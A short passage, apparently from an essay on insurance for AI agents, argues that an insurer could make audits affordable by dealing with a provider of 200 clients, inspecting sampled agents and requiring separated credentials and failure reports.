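The sums are also small for a single client. The accounting firm's £300 discount would not pay for a £1,500 test by a specialist, let alone a £5,000 audit. An insurer would do better to deal with a provider that has 200 such clients, because their discounts add up to £60,000 a year. It could offer all 200 clients the lower price if the provider let it inspect a random sample of their agents, kept each group of clients' credentials separate and reported every serious failure. The provider would gain a selling point,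 and the insurer would reduce the shared risk that makes up just over half the premium.

This would work only if clients wanted the insurance, because a provider whose clients never ask about it could ignore the insurer's conditions. Large buyers could require it in their contracts, as many already do with professional liability cover.
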